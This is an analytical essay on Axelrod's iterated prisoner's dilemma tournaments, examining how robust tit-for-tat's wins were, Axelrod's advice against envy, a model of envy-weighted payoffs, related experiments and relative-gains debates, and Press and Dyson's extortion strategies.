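The same scores can produce a different winner in a different tournament format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the fifteen programs of the first tournament into three groups of five. The top scorer in each group went on to a final round robin, again ranked by points. They worked through all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42 percent of the tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11 percent. The original runner-up won 30 percent, and Stein and Rapoport's program won 25 percent.

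Tit-for-tat did less well in the finals because most of the finalists were nice. They cooperated with each other almost to the end, so they all scored close to 600 points per match, and a late defection worth a few points could decide the order. The kingmakers rarely reached the finals. In a three-player final, lowering one opponent's score by a point also helps a player half as much as earning a point, compared with one fourteenth as much in the original tournament.

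Different entrants could have changed the result. Axelrod found at least three programs that would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first tournament. One was a version of Downing's program that initially assumed its opponents would respond to its moves. It would have averaged 542 points to tit-for-tat's 504. Another, LOOK AHEAD, borrowed its method from chess programs. It had won a preliminary tournament and would have averaged 520.

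The third, tit-for-two-tats, defects only if the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds. It would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, so anyone could have won the tournament by sending it back. Tit-for-two-tats can't outscore an opponent either, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. Unlike tit-for-tat, it can keep falling further behind, since an opponent who defects every other round never provokes it. In the first tournament, it would have gained more points by avoiding long runs of retaliation than it lost by being this forgiving.

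The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats in the second tournament, and it finished 24th. One of its opponents was TESTER, a program by David Gladstein that defected in the first round to test the other player's response. If the other player ever defected, TESTER cooperated once and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it cooperated in the next two rounds and then defected in every other round. Against tit-for-two-tats it could keep alternating until the end, averaging 4 points per round in that phase while tit-for-two-tats averaged 1.5. TESTER could also exploit the improved version of Downing's program. Two people entered that version, and both entries finished in the bottom half.

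TESTER lowered the scores of the more forgiving programs but earned too little from the others to finish higher than 46th. Those lower scores helped tit-for-tat, which retaliated in the second round and got steady cooperation from TESTER after a brief exchange of defections.

Tit-for-tat won the second tournament with an average of 434.7 points per match, against 433.9 for the runner-up, a program by Danny Champion. To see whether the result depended on the mix of entrants, Axelrod constructed six hypothetical tournaments, each giving more weight to a different type of program. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. This is better evidence than a single victory, but the hypothetical tournaments only reweighted the same programs, so they could not show how tit-for-tat would do against new ones.

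Tit-for-tat was the most likely winner of the second tournament in 1980, but chance also played a part, because some of the programs used random numbers. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times with the original programs and match lengths, and tit-for-tat came first in 63 percent of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had finished third in the original tournament, came first in 31 percent, and seven other programs shared the rest.

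Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it also tries to break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or very uncooperative, and if so, it switches to defecting. These additions address two ways tit-for-tat lost points in the first tournament, through long runs of retaliation with programs like Joss's and through cooperating with RANDOM. Even so, in the original field Borufsen's program finished slightly behind tit-for-tat on average.

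Champion's program, the original runner-up, came twelfth by average score in the new runs. Knight and colleagues had first corrected an error in its code that could carry a count over from one match to the next. It is unclear whether the error affected the scores in 1980.

Tit-for-tat would usually still have finished first if a few more programs had entered. Knight and colleagues took 209 programs that had not been in the second tournament and tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of them to the original 63. Tit-for-tat came first in 85 percent of the fields with one extra program, 72 percent of those with two, 61 percent of those with three and 75 percent of those with four. These are percentages of different fields, so they are not directly comparable with the 63 percent for repeated runs of the same field.

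One reason is that the original field was very cooperative. The programs cooperated in about 75 percent of rounds on average, and those near the top cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first victory and written programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. As long as such programs made up most of the field, tit-for-tat could score close to 3 points per round against most opponents, and it lost little to the rest.

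Larger changes to the conditions removed the advantage. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 percent chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program dropped to tenth place but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. When they combined the original and additional programs into a field of 272, without such errors, tit-for-tat did not finish in the top 16. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes a similar result from thousands of simulated tournaments with more than 195 strategies. Strategies that had excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against a wider variety of opponents.

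## Why did Axelrod advise players not to be envious?

In chapter 6 of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod uses his results to make four suggestions for players in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. By envy, he means counting the other player's points as a loss to oneself. He bases his warning against it on how both people and programs played the game.

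### How players come to compare scores

Axelrod often had pairs of students play the game for several dozen rounds. He told them to score as well as they could, as if each point were worth a dollar, and not to mind whether they did a little better or worse than the other player. These instructions did not work. The students wanted to know whether they were doing well, so they compared their scores with the other player's.

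Eventually, one student defected, either to get ahead or just to see what would happen. The other usually defected in return to avoid falling behind. After a period of mutual defection, both noticed that they were earning less than they could have, and one tried to restore cooperation. But the other could not tell whether this was sincere or a trick.

The sociologist James Coleman judged his play in the same way when he played against a computer, measuring his success by whether he was ahead. He did not know that the computer was using tit-for-tat. Being ahead of tit-for-tat shows only that the player's latest move was a defection, and the lead is always exactly 5 points. After 200 rounds, a player with that lead could have 602 points, from cooperating until the last round, or 204, from never cooperating.

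Axelrod's explanation is that people are used to zero-sum contests such as chess. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) recalls one from school. A teacher gave the class a week to find as many words as they could using the letters of "constitutional". On the first day, Axelrod and some classmates found a few dozen each. To win, he then went through a large dictionary page by page, found about 700 words and took the prize.

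Only the ranking counted in that contest, so it made sense for him to compare himself with his classmates. His efforts to win also didn't shorten their lists or lead them to shorten his. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can reduce the other's lead only by defecting, and the other can respond in kind. Axelrod concludes that envy is self-destructive in this game because it leads to defection, which leads to more defection.

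### The comparison he recommended instead

Axelrod suggests that players ask how well someone else could have done in their place. In his notation, V(A|B) is the score of strategy A when it plays strategy B. He recommends comparing V(A|B) with V(A′|B), the score that a different strategy, A′, would have earned against the same opponent. The common mistake is to compare V(A|B) with V(B|A), the opponent's score. A player who meets many opponents should look for the strategy with the highest average score against all of them.

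The score table of the first tournament shows how much the two comparisons can differ. These are the six opponents against which some other program did much better than tit-for-tat:

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's points | Opponent's points | Best score by any program against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joss | 225 | 230 | 540 (Downing) |
| RANDOM | 441 | 442 | 604 (Downing) |
| Feld | 280 | 285 | 436 (Downing) |
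| Tullock | 279 | 284 | 419 (RANDOM) |
| Name withheld | 359 | 362 | 489 (Friedman) |
| Downing | 597 | 597 | 704 (Feld) |

Against the other nine programs, including its own copy, tit-for-tat came within 2 points of the best score.

Tit-for-tat scored only 5 points less than Joss's program when the two played each other, but 315 points less than Downing's program scored against Joss's. This was tit-for-tat's worst result, which is clear from Axelrod's comparison with another player facing the same opponent, but not from a comparison with the opponent's own score. This doesn't mean tit-for-tat should have played like Downing's program, which finished tenth overall.

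The comparison Axelrod recommended is harder to make during a match. He had a full table of scores, whereas a student who is still playing can see the other player's score but not what someone else would have earned in their place. This may be one reason his instructions had so little effect.

He also gives two examples from outside the laboratory. Members of Congress can help each other because the main threat to their seats comes from challengers in their home districts, not from colleagues in other parts of the country. They do have to do better than those challengers. In the second example, a firm resents its supplier's profit and tries to reduce it by paying late. The supplier may respond with slower deliveries, laxer quality control or less timely market news. Axelrod thinks the firm should instead ask whether it could do better with a different way of buying.

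### What the tournaments support

Axelrod advised players not to be envious because he thought that a player's lead over the opponent is a poor measure of success, that envy causes conflict, and that a player loses nothing by letting the opponent do as well or slightly better.

The tournaments strongly support Axelrod's advice not to measure success against the opponent's score, provided that the aim is to collect points. In the first tournament, match wins and total points were almost unrelated, and the program with the most points won no match. But Axelrod had told the entrants to collect points, so the results can't show that a player ought to want points more than victories.

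The claim that envy causes conflict has much less support. In the foreword to Axelrod's memoir, Douglas Hofstadter reports Axelrod's view that the programs are egoists, seeking only to maximise their own scores. Almost half of the game theorists' entries in the first tournament, and about a third of the entries in the second, could defect first. An egoist can do this to earn more points, without caring who is ahead. For example, a program called TRANQUILIZER usually cooperated for about a dozen rounds and then tried a defection. If the opponent did not retaliate, TRANQUILIZER defected more and more often until the opponent's response forced it to stop. Knight and colleagues note that the code is the only surviving description of several programs in the second tournament, so it is hard to know what their designers intended.

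The tournaments show that unprovoked defections, whatever their motive, can set off long retaliation that lowers players' scores. The evidence that envy leads people to defect comes from Axelrod's classes, for which he gives no figures and describes no comparison group. He also acknowledges that some students may have defected first out of curiosity.

His argument is also too broad, because a player can refuse to stay behind without destroying cooperation. A program that defects whenever its score is behind its opponent's, and otherwise cooperates, plays exactly like tit-for-tat in a match without errors. It starts by cooperating because the scores are level. If the opponent defects, the program falls 5 points behind and defects until the opponent cooperates, which makes the scores level again.

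Two such programs cooperate throughout, and they recover from a mistake better than two tit-for-tat players. Suppose one of them defects by accident in round 10. In round 11 the other defects to draw level, while the first cooperates because it is ahead. Both cooperate from then on, and each finishes a 200-round match with 599 points. After the same accident, two tit-for-tat players would finish with only 507 and 502.

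In the classroom, the trouble began when one student defected, often to get ahead. That student could have made the scores level again by cooperating for one round while the other defected. Both players can be content with a level score, but a student who refused to give up the lead, which only one player can hold, kept them both at 1 point per round.

A player loses almost nothing by letting the opponent do slightly better. If an opponent defects in the last round, tit-for-tat gets 0 points for that round instead of 3, and it could avoid this loss only by defecting unprovoked.

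Tit-for-tat gave up few points in the second tournament. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the entries accounted for 96 percent of the variation in tournament scores. Steady cooperation earned an average of 453 points per match. Tit-for-tat scored 453 against three of the five, 452 against another and 446 against TRANQUILIZER.

Axelrod's advice not to be envious applies only when the opponent's lead is small. While TESTER was exploiting it, tit-for-two-tats earned only half as much as it would have from steady cooperation. Axelrod's advice to return defection is meant to prevent such exploitation. A player who follows this advice retaliates to make further defection unprofitable, and has no reason to keep retaliating once the opponent cooperates.

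Axelrod argues that in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma a player can hardly do well unless the opponent does too. This also requires that future rounds matter enough, and it fails if the weight w on the next round is only 0.3. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates then earns 4.3 points, while always defecting earns 5.4 and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5.5. The player now does better by making the opponent do worse, but the reason to defect is still the player's own score rather than envy.

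### The dispute over what "effective" means

Axelrod presented his tournaments as a way to learn how to choose effectively. Rapoport and colleagues object that he never said what "effective" means. It could mean maximising one's own payoff, the two players' joint payoff or the difference between their payoffs, or reaching some target. They think the most natural reading is a player's own expected payoff from repeated dealings with a given partner. That payoff shouldn't depend on what happens between other players, but tit-for-tat's success in the tournaments did depend on it.

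The charge that Axelrod left the aim undefined is hard to sustain. Rapoport and colleagues themselves report that the rules told entrants to maximise their total points, and Axelrod's 1984 book states the aim formally as the highest average of V(A|B). They are right that matches between other programs affected a program's rank, but those matches did not affect its own total. Tit-for-tat's average of 504 points came entirely from its own matches, and the other matches determined whether that was enough for first place. Their point about rank is therefore a good reason not to treat first place as proof that a strategy is effective in general.

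They also argue that Axelrod gave no justification for his criterion and that others are equally reasonable. How much this matters can be checked by applying the criteria they mention to the first tournament, leaving out each program's match against its own copy:

| Criterion | Result for tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Own points | First |
| Joint points of both players | First, with 997.5 per match to 985.9 for Nydegger's program |
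| Matches with at least 590 points | First, with nine |
| Matches with at least 450 points | Behind the runner-up, with nine to the runner-up's ten |
| Average margin over the opponent | Twelfth |

Tit-for-tat therefore does well whether strategies are ranked by individual or joint payoff, though the choice of measure can determine whether it comes first. Among these criteria, it falls in the lower half of the field only when strategies are ranked by the difference between the two players' scores.

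Behr had already ranked the programs in 1981 by the difference between their own scores and their opponents' scores. Axelrod replies in a note that players who care about relative payoff are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because their game is zero-sum. He is right about the model, and it means his advice was never meant for such players. But he gives no reason to care about total points rather than a lead over the opponent. Someone who enters a contest with a single prize, as Axelrod did at school, has a good reason to care about the lead.

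### Should players be "a little bit envious"?

In a more recent study from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper used a much larger set of tournaments to revise Axelrod's suggestions. They still recommend reciprocity, and they recommend not defecting first when there is no noise or when matches are long. But they say that it is fine to be clever and that players should "be a little bit envious".

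They drew fields of 3 to 195 strategies at random and ran four tournaments with each field: one standard, one with noise, one with an uncertain match length, and one with both. This gave 45,600 tournaments, although for the last three types they focused on those with moderate noise and longer matches. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the strategy with the highest average score won, regardless of how many matches it had won.

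The word "envious" refers to two features of how a strategy played. The first is how closely it resembled a zero-determinant strategy, which can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. The researchers find the nearest such strategy and add up the squared differences between the two. A result of 0 means the strategy behaved like a zero-determinant one, and they read a result of 1 as no extortion at all. The second feature is how often the strategy cooperated after a round in which it had defected and its opponent had cooperated.

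The table gives the rank correlation of each feature with a strategy's final place. Since first place has the lowest number, a positive correlation means that higher values of a feature went with worse results.

| Tournament type | Distance from zero-determinant play | Cooperating after defecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Noise | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Uncertain length | 0.46 | 0.16 |
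| Noise and uncertain length | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Strategies therefore tended to do better if they played more like zero-determinant strategies. They also tended to do better if they were slower to return to cooperation after a round in which only they defected, but this relation was weak in standard tournaments.

Being zero-determinant doesn't show that a strategy was meant to get ahead, and neither does defecting again after defecting alone. Many zero-determinant strategies are meant to exploit their opponents, but Ueda proves that tit-for-tat is also zero-determinant, and it can't get ahead of anyone. A strategy that defects again after defecting alone may do so only to earn another 5 points. Defecting again is the best way to play against RANDOM, and it passes Axelrod's own test because nobody else could do better in the same position.

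Glynatsi and colleagues therefore use "envious" to mean willing to exploit the other player, while Axelrod uses it to mean concerned about the other player's score. A player who cares only about its own score can be envious in their sense. Their finding doesn't contradict his warning against envy, but it does conflict with his advice to return cooperation. Tit-for-tat always cooperates after a round in which it alone defected, and the more successful strategies in these tournaments tended to cooperate less often after such rounds.

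Their winners also differed from tit-for-tat in their margins over opponents. The study prints the results of one example tournament, including how often the top five strategies defected while their opponents cooperated, and how often the reverse happened. With Axelrod's payoffs, these figures mean that all five outscored their opponents by an average of 0.5 to 0.6 points per round. All five still cooperated in at least 68 percent of rounds, and the winner in 70 percent. A strategy can thus finish first in a points tournament while being well ahead of its opponents, though the lead may be a by-product of collecting points.

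The researchers suggest that the winners exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. An earlier study had found this pattern in some of the trained strategies that did well here. The new study did not record what happened in each match, so this remains a hypothesis for its own winners. The hypothesis would also help explain why zero-determinant strategies did not reach the top places. They try to exploit every opponent and cannot switch back to cooperation when they meet a strong one.

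A program that exploits selectively must tell exploitable opponents from the rest, and it can lose heavily if it gets this wrong. In Axelrod's second tournament, an entry by Robert Leyland started by cooperating and then tested how much it could get away with. It earned 90 points more than tit-for-tat did against REVISED STATE TRANSITION, which its early cooperation had misled. But it earned 101 points less than tit-for-tat did against TRANQUILIZER and 189 less against another entry, and it finished 49th. In one hypothetical tournament, Axelrod gave REVISED STATE TRANSITION five times its original influence on the scores. Leyland's program won that tournament, the only one of the six hypothetical tournaments that tit-for-tat did not win. Exploitation can therefore score very well if enough of the field can be exploited.

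Axelrod doubted that this kind of success could last. In the second tournament, Paul Harrington's program came eighth and was the only one in the top fifteen that would defect first. It ranked that high because it scored well against low-ranking programs. Axelrod then simulated a series of further tournaments in which programs became more or less common according to their scores. As the low-ranking programs dwindled, Harrington's program had fewer opponents to exploit, and it eventually died out too. Glynatsi and colleagues, by contrast, drew every new field from the same 195 strategies regardless of earlier scores, so their winners never ran out of weak opponents.

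## What happens to cooperation when players want to beat each other?

Axelrod warned players against envy, but he did not say how much of it cooperation can survive. A small change to the payoffs makes it possible to work this out. Suppose that a player tries to maximise

own points − α × (opponent's points).

The envy weight α is the number of its own points that the player would give up to take one point from the opponent. At α = 0 the player cares only about its absolute payoff, and at α = 1 only about its relative payoff. With Axelrod's points, a round is then worth the following to the player:

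| Outcome of the round | Points (own, opponent's) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player defects alone | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Player cooperates alone | 0, 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |

Envy increases the gain from defecting against a cooperator to 2 + 3α and reduces the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection to 2 − 2α. At α = 0.5, the gain is 3.5 and the advantage is only 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma for 0 ≤ α < 1.

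### Why repetition cannot help at α = 1

At α = 1, mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection, and the game is zero-sum. Repeating the game does not bring cooperation back. A player who always defects can never fall behind, so each player can guarantee itself at least 0. Since the two payoffs add up to zero, both players get exactly 0 when their strategies are best replies to each other. If one player's strategy would ever cooperate with an opponent who had defected in every round so far, that opponent could get more than 0 by always defecting, so the two strategies would not be best replies. Both players must therefore defect in the first round, and then in every later round.

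Players who try to beat their opponent can end up with far fewer points than they could have earned. Duersch and colleagues give an example from the game of chicken, in which one driver, the imitator, starts by swerving and copies the other only after scoring less. An opponent who wants points swerves every time, and both drivers earn 3 points per round. If the opponent wants a lead instead, it goes straight and wins the first round 4 to 1. The imitator then goes straight too and never swerves again. The opponent can keep its lead only by continuing to go straight, which earns both of them nothing. After 100 rounds the score is still 4 to 1, when it could have been 300 each.

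### How likely must another round be?

When α is between 0 and 1, cooperation depends on w, the weight given to the next round, which is treated here as the probability that the round takes place. Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself if no other strategy does better against it.

The only alternatives to steady cooperation that need checking against tit-for-tat are always defecting and alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit-for-tat responds only to its opponent's last move, so the opponent always faces a tit-for-tat that is about to cooperate or one that is about to defect. The best move in each situation is the same every time it comes up. If an opponent defects when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, tit-for-tat will defect next. The opponent can then keep defecting, or it can cooperate once so that tit-for-tat cooperates again, and then return to defecting.

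Always defecting gains 2 + 3α in the first round and loses 2 − 2α in every later one. The later losses have a total weight of w/(1 − w), so this does not pay if

w ≥ (2 + 3α)/(4 + α).

Alternating also gains 2 + 3α in the first round. In the second, the player cooperates alone and gets −5α instead of 3 − 3α, a loss of 3 + 2α. The same two rounds then repeat, so alternating does not pay if

w ≥ (2 + 3α)/(3 + 2α).

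This second threshold is higher for every α below 1, so it decides whether tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself.

| Envy weight α | w needed to deter always defecting | w needed to deter alternating | Average match length at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 48 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No finite length |

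Cooperation can survive a lot of envy if the match is long enough. With the w Axelrod announced for his second tournament, tit-for-tat would be a best reply to itself for any α up to about 0.98.

This makes the behaviour of Axelrod's students harder to explain by envy alone. They played for several dozen rounds, so a student who expected the other player to use tit-for-tat would have needed an α of around 0.9 to gain by defecting early. Their later attempts to restore cooperation suggest that they still cared about their own points. They may not have foreseen how the other player would respond.

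Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at a lower w than tit-for-tat because it defects forever once the other player defects. It only needs w to be high enough that a player gains nothing by always defecting. With α at 0.5 and w at 0.8, two grim-trigger players have no reason to defect, but a player facing tit-for-tat does better by alternating between defection and cooperation than by always cooperating. No strategy can sustain steady cooperation below grim trigger's threshold, since permanent defection is the harshest response available.

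A player's threshold depends on its own α, not the opponent's, so one very envious player is enough to end cooperation even if the other cares only about points.

### Do people play for the difference?

Some of the earliest laboratory games seemed to show that players want to beat each other. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits experiments that Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues published between 1959 and 1962. In their Game H4, both players got 4 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 and the other got 1. Cooperating earned a player one point more than defecting, whatever the other did. Yet at least one player defected in 72 percent of plays, and Minas and colleagues concluded that many players were trying to maximise the difference between their own score and the other player's.

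The envy formula can produce this behaviour. Defecting in H4 lowers a player's own score by 1 point and the opponent's by 3, so the formula favours it whenever α is above one third. But if every player had chosen by tossing a coin, at least one of the two would have defected in 75 percent of plays, so the observed 72 percent could reflect confusion or inattention as well as envy. The essay acknowledges this possibility and notes that early experimenters did not routinely check whether participants understood the game.

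The essay also offers a model of its own, in which players lose something only when they are behind. This motive differs from envy as defined here, because such a player does not mind the opponent's points when the scores are level. The player would never give up a 4–4 result for a 3–1 lead, which the essay suggests some participants were doing. In the model, defecting makes sense only for a player who thinks the opponent is likely to defect.

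In the prisoner's dilemma, the two motives have opposite effects on tit-for-tat. Suppose a player loses half a point for every point it falls behind in a round. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, but cooperating alone is now worth −2.5. Alternating becomes less attractive because it requires cooperating alone every other round. Tit-for-tat is then a best reply to itself when w is at least 0.5, compared with 0.67 for a player who cares only about points.

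Kennelly and Fantino (2007), in *The Sharing Game*, tested for envy without an opponent who might defect. They analysed the choices of 200 undergraduates, who each divided points between themselves and a passive second player 20 times. A typical choice was between getting 7 points while the other player got 9 and getting 5 while the other player got 3. The second player did not exist, but half the participants believed it was another person and half believed it was a computer.

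The experiment used five such pairs of options. In each, the participant could give up some points to make the other player lose three times as many. Someone who followed the envy formula would therefore always choose the option that gave them more points if α was below one third, and always the option that gave them fewer if α was above one third.

Some participants did one or the other, but the most common pattern was to choose each option about half the time, which made the totals equal. Almost no value of α predicts this. If α were exactly one third, a participant would be indifferent between the options but would still have no reason to equalise the totals. Most of these participants apparently cared about the gap, but wanted to close it rather than get ahead.

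Participants who received 7 cents per point chose the larger amount 59 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those whose points had no cash value. Consistently choosing the smaller amount was one of the two most common patterns among unpaid participants but not among paid ones. Unpaid points are useful for little except comparison, so participants lose almost nothing by giving them up to get ahead. Experiments that use them may therefore overstate how envious people are when they have something to lose.

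Kennelly and Fantino also showed half the participants a running total of the other player's points. These participants chose the larger amount 48 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the rest. The researchers report that Messick and McClintock also found no significant effect of such a display in 1968, in a game where both players made decisions.

Information about the other player may still matter despite these results. Each option in the Sharing Game already stated what the other player would get, so the display only added up numbers that participants had seen. In experiments on markets with a few firms, participants competed harder when they saw individual profits than when they saw only the group's total output.

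Whether participants believed the other player was a person or a computer made no difference. A participant who took points from a computer could hardly have been trying to make it worse off. Participants made more competitive choices when the task was called a "game" and they were called "players", so some may have assumed they were supposed to win.

People also differ in how much they want to beat the other player. The experiment in *Cooperation and Competitive Goals* first sorted participants by their choices into those who mainly pursued relative gain and those who mainly pursued their own gain. Griesinger et al. describe people's choices with a single parameter for the relative weights they give to their own and the other player's outcomes. An envious person gives the other player's outcome a negative weight.

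The weight can also be positive. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, found that participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. Participants became less willing to sacrifice for people who were unwilling to do the same. The experiments support the claim that some people sometimes play for the difference, but they give no reason to assume that α is generally high.

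### Does envy matter less among many players?

Scholars of international relations have debated a similar question about states. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that states care about how their gains compare with others' as well as about the gains themselves, so one state may refuse an agreement that benefits both if the other would benefit more. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that this concern impedes cooperation between two states, but argues that it matters much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if more than two states are competing.

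Game H4 can be used to test his claim about the original game. An α of 0.5 turns H4 into a prisoner's dilemma, but tit-for-tat is still a best reply to itself as long as w is at least 0.2. With Axelrod's payoffs and the same α, w must be at least 0.875. At α = 1 the threshold is 1 in both games, so starting with a more harmonious game no longer helps.

To test the claim about numbers, suppose that N states deal with each other in pairs and that each compares its points with the average of all the others. A point for a state's partner then raises that average by only 1/(N − 1), so the envy weight on the partner's points is α/(N − 1). This is the same fraction that made an opponent's points matter so little in a large round robin. For states that care only about relative payoff, the threshold becomes (2N + 1)/(3N − 1):

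| Number of states | w needed for tit-for-tat to be a best reply to itself |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 |

Two states that care only about relative payoff can cooperate if there is a third state. When two cooperate, neither gains on the other, but both gain on the third. As the number of states grows, the threshold for cooperation approaches 0.67, the value for players without envy.

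This calculation assumes that a state cares equally about all the others. If it cares about only one rival, adding more states doesn't make cooperation with that rival easier. It can still cooperate with the rest, and has more reason to if doing so puts it ahead of the rival. Snidal allows for something like this when he says relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation if a few states are the most important.

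Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objects that the argument depends on two implicit assumptions that he considers inaccurate. The calculation above does depend on how states make the comparison. If each new competitor mattered as much as the first, without reducing the weight on the others, the threshold would not fall.

According to a research project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods. In his model, two states cooperate while others stay outside. With a public good, such as a cleaner atmosphere, the outsiders benefit too. If everyone benefits equally, a contributing state falls behind every non-contributor by the full cost of its contribution, however many states there are. Snidal's argument is therefore strongest for agreements whose benefits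 go mainly to the states that sign them.

### When is it reasonable to count the other player's points?

Even a player who only wants points has good reason to care how many its opponent gets if the opponent can later use those points against it.

Suppose that each point the opponent holds at the end of the match lets it do half a point of damage to the player. The player's final payoff is then its own points minus half the opponent's, as if it had an α of 0.5, even though it feels no envy and cares only about how much it ends up with. If each point could do more than one point of damage, α would be above 1, and the player would prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation because mutual defection would leave the opponent with fewer points to do damage with.

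Military power is the obvious example. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its main plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil, two nuclear reactors and steps towards normal relations with the United States. The agreement broke down, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* presents this as a case of leaders weighing their relative position against absolute gains. But a government that fears an attack may care about its rival's strength only because its own survival depends on it, so the case does not show a desire to be ahead for its own sake.

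The rules of a contest can also make a high α reasonable, as the single prize did in Axelrod's school contest. A bonus for outscoring a partner has a similar but weaker effect, and a selection process that keeps only the higher scorers can favour players who act as if they were envious. Some people also value being ahead for its own sake. They can use the formula to calculate how many points they lose by pursuing it, but the result doesn't show that they are wrong to want it.

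What could lower α depends on why the player wants to beat the opponent. If the player fears what the opponent will do with its points, an enforceable agreement limiting their use would give the player less reason to count them. If the player is competing for a single prize, the prize rule would have to change. Neither change would lower α for a player who simply enjoys being ahead.

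## Do strategies that never lose a match do better?

A player who always defects never finishes a match behind, but usually earns few points. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) described "extortionate" strategies, which stay ahead while earning more points. An extortionate player cooperates less often than the opponent, but often enough that the opponent gains by cooperating too.

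### How extortion works

An extortion strategy needs to remember only the last round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have ended. In one of Press and Dyson's examples, the player keeps its surplus at three times the opponent's, where a player's surplus is its average score minus the 1 point per round it would get from mutual defection:

player's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

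The strategy uses these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Player's surplus in that round | Opponent's surplus | Player's surplus − 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Player cooperated alone | 1/2 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Player defected alone | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson derive the relation with determinants, but one can also get it by counting how often the player changes its move. In a long match, the player must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back. It switches to defection with a probability of 4/26 after mutual cooperation and 13/26 after cooperating alone. It switches back with a probability of 7/26 after defecting alone, and never after mutual defection. The shares of rounds that end in each way must therefore satisfy

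4 × (both cooperate) + 13 × (player cooperates alone) = 7 × (player defects alone).

These are the numbers in the last column of the table, so the column averages zero over a long match, which means the player's surplus is three times the opponent's. The opponent's moves affect how often each outcome occurs, but not this relationship. Press and Dyson prove that this holds even if the opponent has a longer memory.

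Tit-for-tat is the special case in which the multiple is 1, so the two averages are equal.

With a multiple above 1, the extortioner's long-run average cannot be lower than the opponent's. The relation gives both players' surpluses the same sign, and they can't both be negative because the two players together always earn at least 2 points per round. So either both surpluses are zero, or both are positive and the extortioner's is larger.

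### Why an opponent gives in

The opponent still decides how much there is to share. If it plays in one of three simple ways against this strategy, the long-run averages are:

| How the opponent plays | Opponent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An opponent who cares only about its own points does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then defects in 4 of every 11 rounds and earns more than the 3 points per round it would get from mutual cooperation. Defecting more would reduce the extortioner's lead but also lower the opponent's own score.

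A larger multiple gives the extortioner more, up to a limit of 4.33 points per round. But the opponent's score for cooperating falls towards the 1 point it could get by defecting, so an extortioner who asks for too much gives it little reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent who knows nothing about extortion and keeps making small changes that raise its own score. With a multiple of 5, the opponent ended up at 1.59 points per round and the extortioner at 3.94. They show ten runs, which differ in how easily the opponent can change each part of its strategy, and all ten ended this way. So did many others they tried, but they have no proof that it always happens.

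The result depends on the extortioner keeping its strategy fixed while the opponent adapts. An opponent who thinks the extortioner might change strategy can refuse to cooperate until offered better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing lowers the opponent's score at first, and the opponent benefits only if the extortioner eventually gives way.

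Against an opponent who adapts in the simple way, extortion earns more points than tit-for-tat and also does better relative to the opponent's score. Such an opponent would learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat too, but tit-for-tat would earn only 3 points per round. Extortion loses this advantage against opponents who do not give in.

### When extortioners meet

If two players both use the strategy above, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both players average 1 point per round in the long run. If both start by cooperating, they cooperate for a while, but once both defect in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. They can expect about 213 points each from a 200-round match, compared with 600 each for two tit-for-tat players.

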